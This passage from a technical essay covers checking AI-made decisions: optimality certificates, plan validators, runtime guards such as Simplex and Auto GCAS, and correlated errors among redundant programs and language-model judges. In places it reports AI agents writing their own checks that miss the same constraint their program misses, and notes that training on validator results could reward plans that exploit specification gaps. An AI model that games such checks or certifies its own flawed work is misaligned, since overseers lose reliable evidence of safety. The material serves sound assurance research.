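*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) applies this principle to large grids. Economic dispatch means setting the output levels of plants that are already on. Trained models can come within 1% of the lowest cost on average, but the gap is orders of magnitude larger even on some inputs similar to their training data. The hybrid system therefore uses learned dual values to bound the gap for each case, and passes the case to a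 conventional solver if the bound is too large. With a maximum gap of 2%, it ran more than 1,000 times as fast as a conventional solver. In the example with poor dual values, it would have rejected a good schedule and run the solver, which wastes time but is safe.

*Tightening optimality gap with confidence through conformal prediction* (2025) describes statistical bounds for the same kind of system. Conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers to choose a margin that should hold in a set share of similar future cases, such as 95%. This can give a tighter bound, but the bound might not hold for tonight's schedule.

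Now suppose the only line from plant 1 can carry just 80 MW, and the specification omits this limit. The proposed schedule would overload the line by 20 MW, yet its certificate still passes every test. The calculation is correct, and it's still true that no safe schedule costs less than 4,500. But the proposed schedule is unsafe, and the checker can't detect this because it tests the schedule only against the specification.

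Once the specification includes the line, the best schedule is 80 MW and 70 MW, at a cost of 5,100. The dual values, 50 for demand and 30 for the line, confirm this minimum, since 150 × 50 − 80 × 30 = 5,100. The original specification left out the line, and a certificate can't detect that kind of error.

### Permissible plans and best plans

The dual values gave an exact answer in this example because the plants could run at any level up to their limits. Suppose there is no line limit, but plant 2 must produce at least 60 MW whenever it is on. The best schedule is now 90 MW from plant 1 and 60 MW from plant 2, at a cost of 4,800. Dual values prove only that the cost is at least 4,500, because the method allows plant 2 to be partly on.

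Closing that gap takes a proof by cases. If plant 2 is off, plant 1 can't meet the demand. If plant 2 is on, the cost is 20 × 150 + 30*g*₂, which is at least 3,000 + 1,800 = 4,800. One on-or-off choice needs only two cases, but the Irish test system from the first section has 3,672 such choices, and so up to 2³⁶⁷² combinations. Solvers can rule out huge groups of combinations at once, but a full record of how they did so may be too long to check quickly. Nobody knows how to produce a short proof in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that there is a way.

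| Question | Certificate for "yes" | Certificate for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Can two rooms hold these chemicals safely? | A room for each chemical | An odd loop of dangerous pairs |
| Can plants with adjustable output meet demand for at most this cost? | The schedule | Dual values |
| Can plants that must be switched on or off do so? | The schedule | None that is always short |
| Can a plan of at most ten steps reach the goal? | The plan | None that is always short |
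| Is this treatment the best one for this patient? | None | None |

The treatment question has no certificate because nobody can see what the rejected treatment would have done.

Researchers who test language models on planning problems also check permissibility and optimality separately. They often write the problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which lists the available actions, the conditions each one requires and the changes it makes. For example, a utility may have to move the load from line A to line B before isolating line A, and isolate line A before repairing it. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) describes how a validator goes through a proposed plan one action at a time, checks each action's conditions against the current state, and finally checks that the goal holds.

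The validator rejects the plan if it isolates line A without moving the load first. VAL, the standard validator, also identifies the first action whose conditions fail. A plan that isolates and reconnects the line twice before repairing it would pass, although it is longer than necessary. To catch unnecessary steps, *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) uses a separate planning program to find the shortest possible plan and compares the lengths. Finding the shortest plan requires the kind of search that a quick check is supposed to avoid.

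*Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) reports that the plan validator VAL couldn't handle some features of the problems, so the study used a different test to check whether the model's actions could be executed. According to *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), most systems use VAL to filter plans, repair them or clean datasets, and rarely use its results to train the model. Training on those results might improve the plans, but it would also reward any plan that exploits a gap in the specification.

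Language models have become much better at planning. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that the best of them perform about as well as dedicated planning programs. A user with a sound validator doesn't need to know whether that result holds for her own problem, because the validator checks the specific plan she was given.

### An AI-written part for a wing

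Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same reasoning to engineering designs. They argue that it doesn't matter how an AI system produced a design if conventional and well-assured verification tools accept it. However, a design may be so original that the tools can't analyse it. For example, a simulator might not be able to handle an aeroplane whose left and right sides differ.

Tan tried the approach on a segment of wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. The analysis had 17 units of work. An AI system's output could go forward based on an automatic check alone in only one of them, writing the program that generates the part's three-dimensional shape. Six units used conventional software without AI, four used AI drafts that a person had to accept, and six used AI only for advice. Tan kept conventional software wherever a check would just repeat the calculation, since AI would add nothing there.

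The AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, had no access to the checker or to an engineer's reference design. The checker ran the model's program and measured the resulting shape, including its holes, stiffeners, areas and overall dimensions. Tan had already tested the checker on 32 cases, some deliberately altered versions of the reference design, and it gave the expected verdict each time. This is good evidence that the checker is sound, but not proof. The model's first program passed all 23 checks. Tan points out that one success does not show how often the model would succeed, and that the assurance comes from the checker.

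A part with the right shape may still be too weak. Conventional software calculated the stresses by dividing the part into small elements, a method that engineers trust only if the result changes little as the elements get smaller. Tan had decided in advance that the stress could change by at most 5% when the number of elements increased from 12,152 to 47,046.

In the flange, a strip along the edge of the spar, the relevant stress rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, a difference of 25.9% relative to the higher value. This was well below the metal's yield limit of 469 megapascals, but the stress hadn't settled, and a finer calculation might have raised it again. So none of the four stress criteria passed, and Tan referred them to engineering judgement. The buckling criteria passed because those results had settled and the lowest safety factor was 4.8, above the required 1.5.

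The run also exposed a fidelity problem. Tan had expected a misleading local peak where the clamp holds the spar, and had written the rule to exclude that area. The peak appeared instead at the other end, where the load enters. Tan recorded this as a limitation but did not change the rule for that run, because changing it after seeing the result would have made it easy to choose a rule that the part passed.

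This was a single run on a single part. Tan devised the framework, approved the rules and made the final judgements. Tan doesn't claim that the part is safe or that the method saves work.

### When a program and its checks share a mistake

Checks offer less protection if the system that made the decision also wrote them. *VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to schedule 36 operations in a hospital with one robotic scope. Two operations that needed the scope couldn't overlap, even in different rooms. The agent left this constraint out of both its scheduling program and the checks it wrote for that program. Its schedule passed those checks but failed an independent evaluation.

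VERAS adds checks based on the original task and its data. Fixed programs examine the finished decisions and record which kinds of constraint the programs cover. If the programs don't cover every kind, a second AI agent, which hasn't seen the first agent's working history, looks for violations they missed. VERAS uses the findings to repair the solution and then tries to improve it, discarding any revision that makes the detected violations worse.

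Ma and colleagues tested VERAS on 107 planning tasks, in which a solution had to satisfy the constraints and be reasonably good. VERAS passed 46 tasks (43.0%), compared with a published result of 38 (35.5%) for the coding agent Codex using the same language model. Five of the eight extra passes came from the 34 hardest tasks. In a smaller test on six hard tasks, removing the second AI agent reduced the passes from five to none, though six tasks are too few to measure the agent's effect reliably.

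VERAS failed more than half the tasks, even though the comparison with Codex probably favored it. Its developers studied its failures on these same tasks while building it, and they didn't rerun Codex or give both systems equal computing power.

They also used VERAS to plan investment and operation for a power distribution network with 54 connection points. The plan cost $39.4 million a year, 6.3% less than the better of two plans from expert-designed models, and it passed an independent audit of its constraints and costs. But they selected this run for reporting, and in another case study, on data centres, a second VERAS run did worse than Codex alone.

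Ma and colleagues stress that passing all the fixed checks shows only that a solution satisfies the constraints those checks cover. The second agent may find other constraints, but it can also miss the same ones as the first agent. A hospital would still need someone who knows about the robotic scope to make sure the specification includes it.

### Translating rules into logic

Writing specifications by hand is slow, so researchers use language models to translate written rules into formal logic, a process called automatic formalization. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a common procedure in which the model writes a formal version, a verification tool analyses it, and the model uses any error report to try again until the tool finds nothing wrong.

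The tool can detect some errors, such as contradictions, but the translation can be wrong without containing any. Suppose a hospital's rule is "Do not give drugs A and B together unless a consultant approves and a nurse monitors the patient." With C for approval and M for monitoring, the correct translation is

(A ∧ B) → (C ∧ M),

which means that if the patient gets both drugs, there must be both approval and monitoring. A model might instead write

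(A ∧ B) → (C ∨ M),

which requires only one of the two. This is also perfectly good logic, so the tool may have no reason to object. A checker built from it would accept a prescription that a consultant had approved but that nobody was monitoring.

Errors can also come from the rule itself. "Within 24 hours of surgery" might mean before the operation, after it, or either. Tan also lists unstated conventions, incorrectly copied thresholds, and translations that cover less than the rule does as sources of error. The repair loop can introduce errors too. If the tool reports that no treatment plan satisfies all the rules, the model can remove the conflict by weakening a rule that it had translated correctly.

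If a second person or model translates the rule separately, a solver can search for a case where the two translations disagree. Here the solver would find a patient who receives both drugs with approval but no monitoring. A doctor can easily decide whether the rule allows that, even if she can't read the logic. The method fails if both translators make the same mistake. Tan adds that programs can check whether units are consistent, thresholds match the source table and the translation covers every clause.

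### When a checker rejects correct work

A faulty specification can also lead a checker to reject good outputs. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real projects, in which an AI model must fix a fault and pass tests it can't see. Three experts reviewed each problem before it was included.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models hadn't solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems turned out to have serious flaws. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required unnecessary implementation details. In 18.8%, they tested for features that weren't in the problem description. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct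 fix that used another name would fail.

The audit covered problems that a model had often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of all 500, and the unaudited problems may include more.

Passing can also be misleading when the tests require something the task description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning showed that it recalled a parameter from the project's release notes. The tests required that parameter, but the description didn't mention it. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

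Wrongly rejecting a good answer only lowers a score in a benchmark, but in a safety-critical field the harm depends on what happens next. Tan's framework requires a stated fallback for when an automatic check rejects an AI output, though Tan notes that the fallback may not produce anything usable either. For example, if a checker rejects a good power schedule ten minutes before the deadline, the operator may have to use a worse one.

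## How can unsafe decisions be stopped while the system is running?

A guard is a component that watches decisions while a system is running and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. If a checker rejects tomorrow's power schedule, the operator can usually ask for another one, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs something safe to do immediately.

The usual arrangement has three parts. A primary controller, which may be an unverified neural network, proposes actions. A monitor tests each proposed action, and a fallback controller takes over when the monitor rejects one. Engineers keep the fallback simple enough to verify. For example, a car's fallback might only brake in its lane.

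*GURU* (2026) credits this arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture, to Sha (2001). Engineers first used it to test new controllers safely on critical equipment (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025), and researchers now also use it to supervise machine learning. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that developers can change the primary controller without verifying the guard again, because the guard's safety argument doesn't depend on how the primary controller works. They still want some evidence that the primary controller is safe, which the guard would supplement.

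### What the monitor has to test

The monitor has to keep the system in recoverable states, meaning states from which the fallback can still keep it safe. Checking that nothing has gone wrong yet is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall, but no fallback can stop it in time.

Each check has four steps:

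1. The monitor reads the current state, such as the car's speed and the distance to the obstacle ahead.
2. It predicts where the primary's proposed action would leave the system by the next check.
3. It tests whether the fallback could still keep the system safe from there.
4. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the fallback takes over.

Let R be the set of recoverable states, *x* the current state, and *f(x, u)* the state that action *u* would lead to by the next check. The monitor allows *u* only if

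*f(x, u)* ∈ R.

If the system starts in R, the set of states from which the fallback can keep it safe, every action the monitor allows leaves it in R. When the monitor rejects an action, the system is still in R, so the fallback can keep it safe. The system therefore stays safe even if the primary controller proposes the worst possible action every time. This argument assumes that the predictions are accurate, that they cover the moments between checks, and that the fallback works.

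Engineers can calculate R in advance, which makes each check quick. But for complicated systems they can often calculate only a small part of R, so the guard intervenes more than it needs to. The alternative is to simulate the fallback at every check. A simulation can't run forever, so it has to end in a state engineers already know is safe, such as a car at a standstill. Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions can become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

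### How a wrong distance defeats a correct guard

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback starts braking after a delay of 0.5 seconds and slows the car by 6 m/s every second. With speed *v*, delay *t* and braking rate *a*, the car needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m.

The monitor can leave the primary controller in control as long as the gap will still be at least 43.3 m at the next check. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 m between checks at constant speed, so the current gap must be at least 45.3 m.

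Now suppose the sensors overstate the distance by 10 m. Leaving aside the 2 m between checks, the fallback takes over when the measured gap is 43.3 m and the true gap is 33.3 m. The car uses 10 m of that before the brakes act and has 23.3 m left. Its speed on impact is

√(20² − 2 × 6 × 23.3) = √120 ≈ 11 m/s,

or about 39 km/h. The formula is right and the program may implement it perfectly, but the guarantee fails because it depended on the true distance.

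A wrong assumption about the road has a similar effect. If a wet surface reduces the braking rate to 4 m/s², the car needs 10 + 50 = 60 m to stop. A guard that assumes a dry road will start braking at 43.3 m, so the car will hit the obstacle at about 11.5 m/s.

Engineers can allow for both errors by assuming the worst case. A car that must cope with a wet road and a 10 m measurement error needs a measured gap of 70 m. The guarantee then holds as long as the errors stay within those bounds, although the car will often brake much earlier than necessary. Such a margin does not help if the sensors fail to detect the obstacle.

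### Guards that have flown

The best-documented guard in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), prevents human fighter pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The system predicts collisions from navigation data, the aircraft's known performance and a stored terrain map. At the last moment, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

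Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Air Combat Command reports that in tests ending in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014.

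Engineers can calculate from an aircraft's speed and flight path whether it would have crashed without the system's intervention. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* covers two cases from 2020 in which the pilots woke during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft. The Air Force Safety Center concluded that the pilots would have acted too late on their own. But a count of saves leaves out needless interventions and any crashes the system failed to prevent.

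Auto GCAS takes full control when it acts. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a guard called Guardrails that takes control gradually. Its fallback is a level 180-degree turn. The guard repeatedly simulates this turn and calculates *h*, the margin by which the aircraft would stay within its limits. It then blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command,

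where λ = *e*^(−β*h*) as long as *h* is not negative, and β is a setting that determines how early the guard acts. If β is 1, the fallback has about 5% of the control at a margin of 3, about 61% at a margin of 0.5 and all of it at zero.

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. In 14 tests over five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The team counts all 14 tests as successes, and the aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits.

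However, the aircraft exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g, because its response to commands was more complicated than the guard's model assumed. The model treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the fallback. In some tests it lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits to the guard's specification to prevent this.

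Evidence for guards on learned controllers is at an earlier stage. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports simulations in which a guard kept a neural network within its limits on a detailed model of the VISTA aircraft. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) studied a guard for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. It maintained safety when they deliberately introduced faults and when the primary controller had learned by imitation. The guard can switch between several fallbacks to suit the situation, which gives the primary controller more room to act than a single fallback would.

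These runtime guards do not verify the learned controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes their purpose as limiting the controller's authority, since complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible.

### When the guard shares the AI's picture of the world

Auto GCAS has an advantage over a self-driving car because the ground doesn't move and engineers can map it beforehand. A car has to detect pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles as it drives, which generally requires machine learning.

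Bloomfield and Rushby divide a system such as a self-driving car into a perception part and an action part. The perception part builds a local model, which records what is around the car and where, and the action part uses this model to decide what to do. Engineers can write and verify a guard that blocks unsafe actions, because the physics of braking is well understood. But if the guard takes its distances from the AI's local model, errors in the model can make the guard fail too. For example, it can't protect a pedestrian who is missing from the model.

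A system can also detect an object without producing the information a guard needs. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds, the software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it never established where she was heading. A guard that relied on the same software could not have checked the car's decisions against her path.

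One response is to give the guard its own perception system. If each system misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million encounters. But if one encounter in 100,000 is so unusual that both systems fail, the true rate is at least 1,000 times higher.

Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to establish independence to the degree required. Some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. They mention an accident in which a pedestrian was thrown under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi, and doubt that any test set would have included such a case. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also notes that learned components tend to share faults, which is a reason to use different algorithms or different kinds of sensor instead of copies.

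Two separate local models can also disagree and cause false alarms. Developers can combine the systems' results into one model, but the Uber software already combined data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and did it badly. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer having the local model predict what the sensors should detect next. If a car ahead disappears from the data, the system treats this as a surprise and looks for an explanation, such as a white lorry that the cameras can't distinguish from the clouds. Bloomfield and Rushby expect only modest assurance from this method too.

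### A crude backup

Strong assurance requires a guard that doesn't depend on machine learning for either perception or action. In a car, this could be a radar and a conventional program that brakes for any large object ahead. Engineers can analyse it the way they analyse other safety equipment. But it can't identify the object, so it may brake as hard for a cardboard box as for a concrete block.

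Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding another AI system between the primary and the backup. Suppose the primary correctly identifies a cardboard box and plans to drive over it, but the backup would detect an obstruction and brake hard. The intermediate system also treats the box as an unidentified object, but it detects the box earlier and can change lanes before the backup has to act. The purpose of the intermediate system is to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers and other drivers to tolerate. Nobody has to prove that it always works, because the backup can still brake if it fails.

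Nuclear power stations have similar layers of protection. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system stops it if it leaves those bounds. The strong safety claim applies to the shutdown system, while the limitation system reduces how often the plant has to shut down.

The table summarises Bloomfield and Rushby's eight architectures.

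| Arrangement | Main weakness | Assurance of safety |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Any error can lead to an unsafe action | Not established |
| AI with a guard that uses the same local model | The guard can't protect anyone missing from the model | Not established |
| AI with a guard that has its own AI perception | Both perception systems may fail on the same scene | Not established |
| Several AI perception systems feeding one local model, with a guard | Shared failures, and mistakes in combining the data | Weak |
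| AI with a conventional backup | Frequent and abrupt interventions | Strong, for the hazards the backup covers |
| AI with both a guard that uses the same local model and a conventional backup | Perception errors leave the backup to act alone | Strong, with fewer interventions |
| Several AI perception systems, a guard and a conventional backup | More parts to design and coordinate | Strong, with some assurance that interventions are rare |
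| The same, with a different backup for each set of conditions | The system may select the wrong backup | Strong, if the selection is also assured |

A backup system gives assurance only against the hazards it covers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but didn't work at all against sideways collisions at junctions. A self-driving car with only such a system as its backup would have no assured protection at junctions.

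One counterargument is that accidents have many causes but few last-second remedies, essentially braking or swerving, so a small set of conventional backups could be enough. Developers would still have to show that the car chooses the right response each time, and swerving is safe only if the space the car swerves into is empty.

### Narrow operating domains

A guard has less to do if the system operates only under limited conditions. Suppose a car's backup radar reliably detects obstacles up to 60 m away. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a braking rate of 6 m/s², the highest speed at which the car can stop within that distance is 24 m/s (86 km/h), since

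24 × 0.5 + 24²/(2 × 6) = 12 + 48 = 60 m.

The developers can include a maximum speed of 24 m/s in the operating domain. On a wet road, where the car brakes at 4 m/s², the limit falls to 20 m/s. If the car stayed at 24 m/s because its software didn't detect the rain, it would need 84 m to stop. It would hit an obstacle first detected 60 m away at a speed of about 14 m/s.

When a backup covers only a narrow domain, part of the problem becomes recognising whether the system is in that domain. Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing the domain into smaller ones, called micro-ODDs (operational design domains), each with its own backup. In traffic, the backup could use radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, it could use cameras to look further ahead and slow the car more gently, with conventional software interpreting the images. They think recognising the current micro-ODD may be simple enough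 to do without AI. The system also has to detect a change of micro-ODD early enough to slow down or hand over before the old backup becomes inadequate.

Developers can sometimes remove a hazard altogether. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus on an isolated track doesn't need to recognise cyclists. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation with another. The plan allowed only clear weather, two aircraft and a fixed range of altitudes, with a safety pilot ready to take control. Because the minimum altitude was above the terrain, the guard had to prevent collisions with the other aircraft but not with the ground.

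Good results under such conditions don't show that the same guard would work elsewhere. A narrow domain also makes the system less useful, and a company that wants to sell more vehicles has a reason to widen the domain.

### False alarms, late interventions and unsafe fallbacks

A guard checks so often that even a very low error rate can cause many false alarms. A guard that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million wrongly triggers emergency braking, each car will brake needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would make about 360 needless emergency stops daily.

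Requiring three alarms in a row would remove most isolated errors, but it would delay real interventions by two checks, or 0.2 seconds. At 20 m/s, the car covers 4 m in that time. The developers would have to add those 4 m to the required gap, or the car in the braking example would hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The larger gap would make the guard intervene earlier in ordinary driving.

Developers also have to decide when the primary gets control back. Returning control as soon as the state is safe can make the system switch rapidly back and forth. Keeping the fallback in charge until a stricter condition holds avoids this but interrupts the primary for longer. A guard can also affect performance without ever acting, because the primary may have to avoid safe manoeuvres that are likely to trigger it.

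Guards depend on a safe fallback, but some systems have no safe way to stop. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that its fallback could be to circle in airspace known to be clear, which works only until the fuel runs low. A car that brakes hard may be hit by the vehicle behind. Even if it stops safely for its passengers, it may block an ambulance, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. Shutting down a nuclear reactor can require expert operators as well as automatic equipment.

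A series of actions that are each safe can still end badly. An electric ambulance, for example, might avoid every obstacle on a long detour but run out of charge before it reaches the hospital. Most existing guards check for immediate dangers such as collisions, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). The paper's own guard also checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its task with its remaining resources.

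Medicine has some of the hardest cases. A guard on a sepsis system could block a vasopressor dose above the hospital's limit, but it would then need a fallback. Stopping the drug could let the patient's blood pressure fall dangerously, and continuing the previous dose could be wrong if the patient's condition has changed. If the fallback is to alert a doctor, the patient's safety depends on whether the doctor responds in time and makes a good decision.

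## Can a second opinion, from a machine or a person, replace an exact check?

A second opinion can expose mistakes that no exact check covers. But agreement between two judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because both can make the same mistake.

People turn to second opinions when they have no exact way to check an answer, as with the sepsis dose. Software testers call this the oracle problem. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the simpler example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. A user can easily confirm that the roads on the route exist and connect, but not that no shorter route exists. A certificate would let the user check this too, but ordinary route planners don't supply one.

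### Checking outputs against each other

Metamorphic testing looks for mistakes by running a program on related inputs and checking whether the outputs are consistent. If every road is two-way, the shortest distance from an ambulance station to a hospital must equal the shortest distance back. A program that gives 34 km one way and 31 km the other is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know the true distance. Chen and colleagues also suggest splitting the route. If the shortest route passes through a junction, the shortest distances from the station to the junction and from the junction to the hospital must add up to the total.

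Mathematical functions have many relations of this sort. For any angle *x* in radians,

sin(π − *x*) = sin *x*.

A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can run the program on 1.2 and on π − 1.2 (about 1.9416), which have the same sine. If the results are 0.9320 and 0.9231, at least one is wrong, though the tester can't tell which from this comparison alone.

The method can also find faults in a program whose first answer was correct. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a program looks up numbers in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It correctly finds 25 in sixth place, but it skips an entry each time it moves to the right-hand part of the list. Looking up the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, exposes the fault because the program finds neither.

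For an AI system that recommends doses, one relation is that changing the patient's record number must not change the dose. A hospital could test this without knowing the right dose for any patient, by giving 1,000 past records new random numbers and running the system on both versions. If 12 doses change, the system is using the record number, which has no medical meaning. It might have learned to do so because the hospital issues numbers in order, so a low number indicates a long-standing patient.

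A system can satisfy every relation and still be wrong. A recommender that gives all patients ten times the right dose passes the record-number test. Similarly, a sine program that always returns 0 satisfies the relation above. Testers can rule that program out by adding a second relation,

sin² *x* + sin²(π/2 − *x*) = 1,

but a program that returns −sin *x* satisfies both. A single known value, sin(π/2) = 1, exposes it immediately. A few trusted answers can therefore be worth more than another relation, if anybody has them.

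The relations can also be wrong, even when they sound reasonable. "A patient with lower blood pressure should never get less fluid" can fail when the pressure is low because the heart is failing, since more fluid may then do harm. A relation is a partial specification, so it has the same fidelity problem as any other specification. The record-number relation avoids this problem because it relies on almost no medical knowledge, but it therefore reveals almost nothing about whether the dose suits the patient.

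Chen and colleagues point out that the method also works once a system is in use. A hospital could run the recommender twice for each new patient, under two different record numbers, and call a pharmacist if the doses differ.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Another approach is to ask a second judge, such as another program, AI system or person. If two judges each err in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both err in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. On a yes-or-no question, about one in 360 of the answers they agree on would then be wrong.

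Independence means that one judge's error makes the other's no more likely. Let *e* be the error rate of each judge and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. The probability that both err is

*e*² + ρ*e*(1 − *e*).

The table applies this formula to two judges who are each wrong 5% of the time. Researchers have measured correlations near 0.2 and 0.56 among language models acting as judges (described below).

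| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.25% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| They disagree | 9.5% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Both wrong | 0.25% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 0.28% | 1.3% | 3.0% |

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.56, adding the second judge reduces the chance of accepting a wrong answer only from 5% to 3%. The judges disagree less than half as often as independent judges would. Someone who looked only at the disagreement rate would therefore think this pair more reliable than an independent pair, even though its agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

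Disagreement between two judges is useful however correlated their errors are. If a question has one right answer and the judges differ, at least one is wrong, and somebody can investigate. Engineers have long used this where they have a safe fallback. Two separately written programs controlled the wing flaps and slats of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected itself, and backup procedures let the crew fly and land safely without it. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the results differed. Both arrangements handle a fault in one program well, but neither helps when both programs make the same mistake.

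### Programs that fail together

Those two examples come from *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson (1986). At the time, engineers proposed making critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and putting the versions' outputs to a vote. Some argued that each version could then be less reliable than a single program would have to be. They assumed that programs written independently fail independently.

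To test that assumption, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program that earlier researchers had tested on several million cases.

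Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the measured rates, there would have been about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, so sharing a university didn't explain the result. The programmers had worked separately but made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by measuring the angle at one point between the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles,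 which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of the programs.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. Each of 23 language models wrote the program in three programming languages from the original specification, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Switching to a different AI company or programming language didn't eliminate these shared failures.

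Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and took the majority result in each. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the groups never failed. This threefold improvement takes little effort now that an AI system can write another version in minutes. But if the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one failure per million, so a safety argument that assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than a hundred.

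The two studies differ about the cause. Knight and Leveson had corrected their specification after an earlier experiment, and thought that none of the shared faults they examined came from ambiguity in it. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors in their programs to hard or ambiguous parts of the same specification. The difference matters because clearer wording can remove an ambiguity but doesn't make the geometry easier. In either case, writing more programs from the same specification leaves the common cause in place.

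Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program and might not hold for others. They also noted that hardware engineers study how duplicated parts could fail together and change the design accordingly, rather than relying on chance to make them fail separately. An aircraft had recently crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three copies of a part.

### Language models as judges

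Developers now often use one language model to judge the output of another, or have several models vote. This takes little time or money, and it works on outputs that no checker can handle, such as the reasoning behind a treatment plan. Its value depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For another 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Pairs from the same company tended to agree more on their errors, as did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

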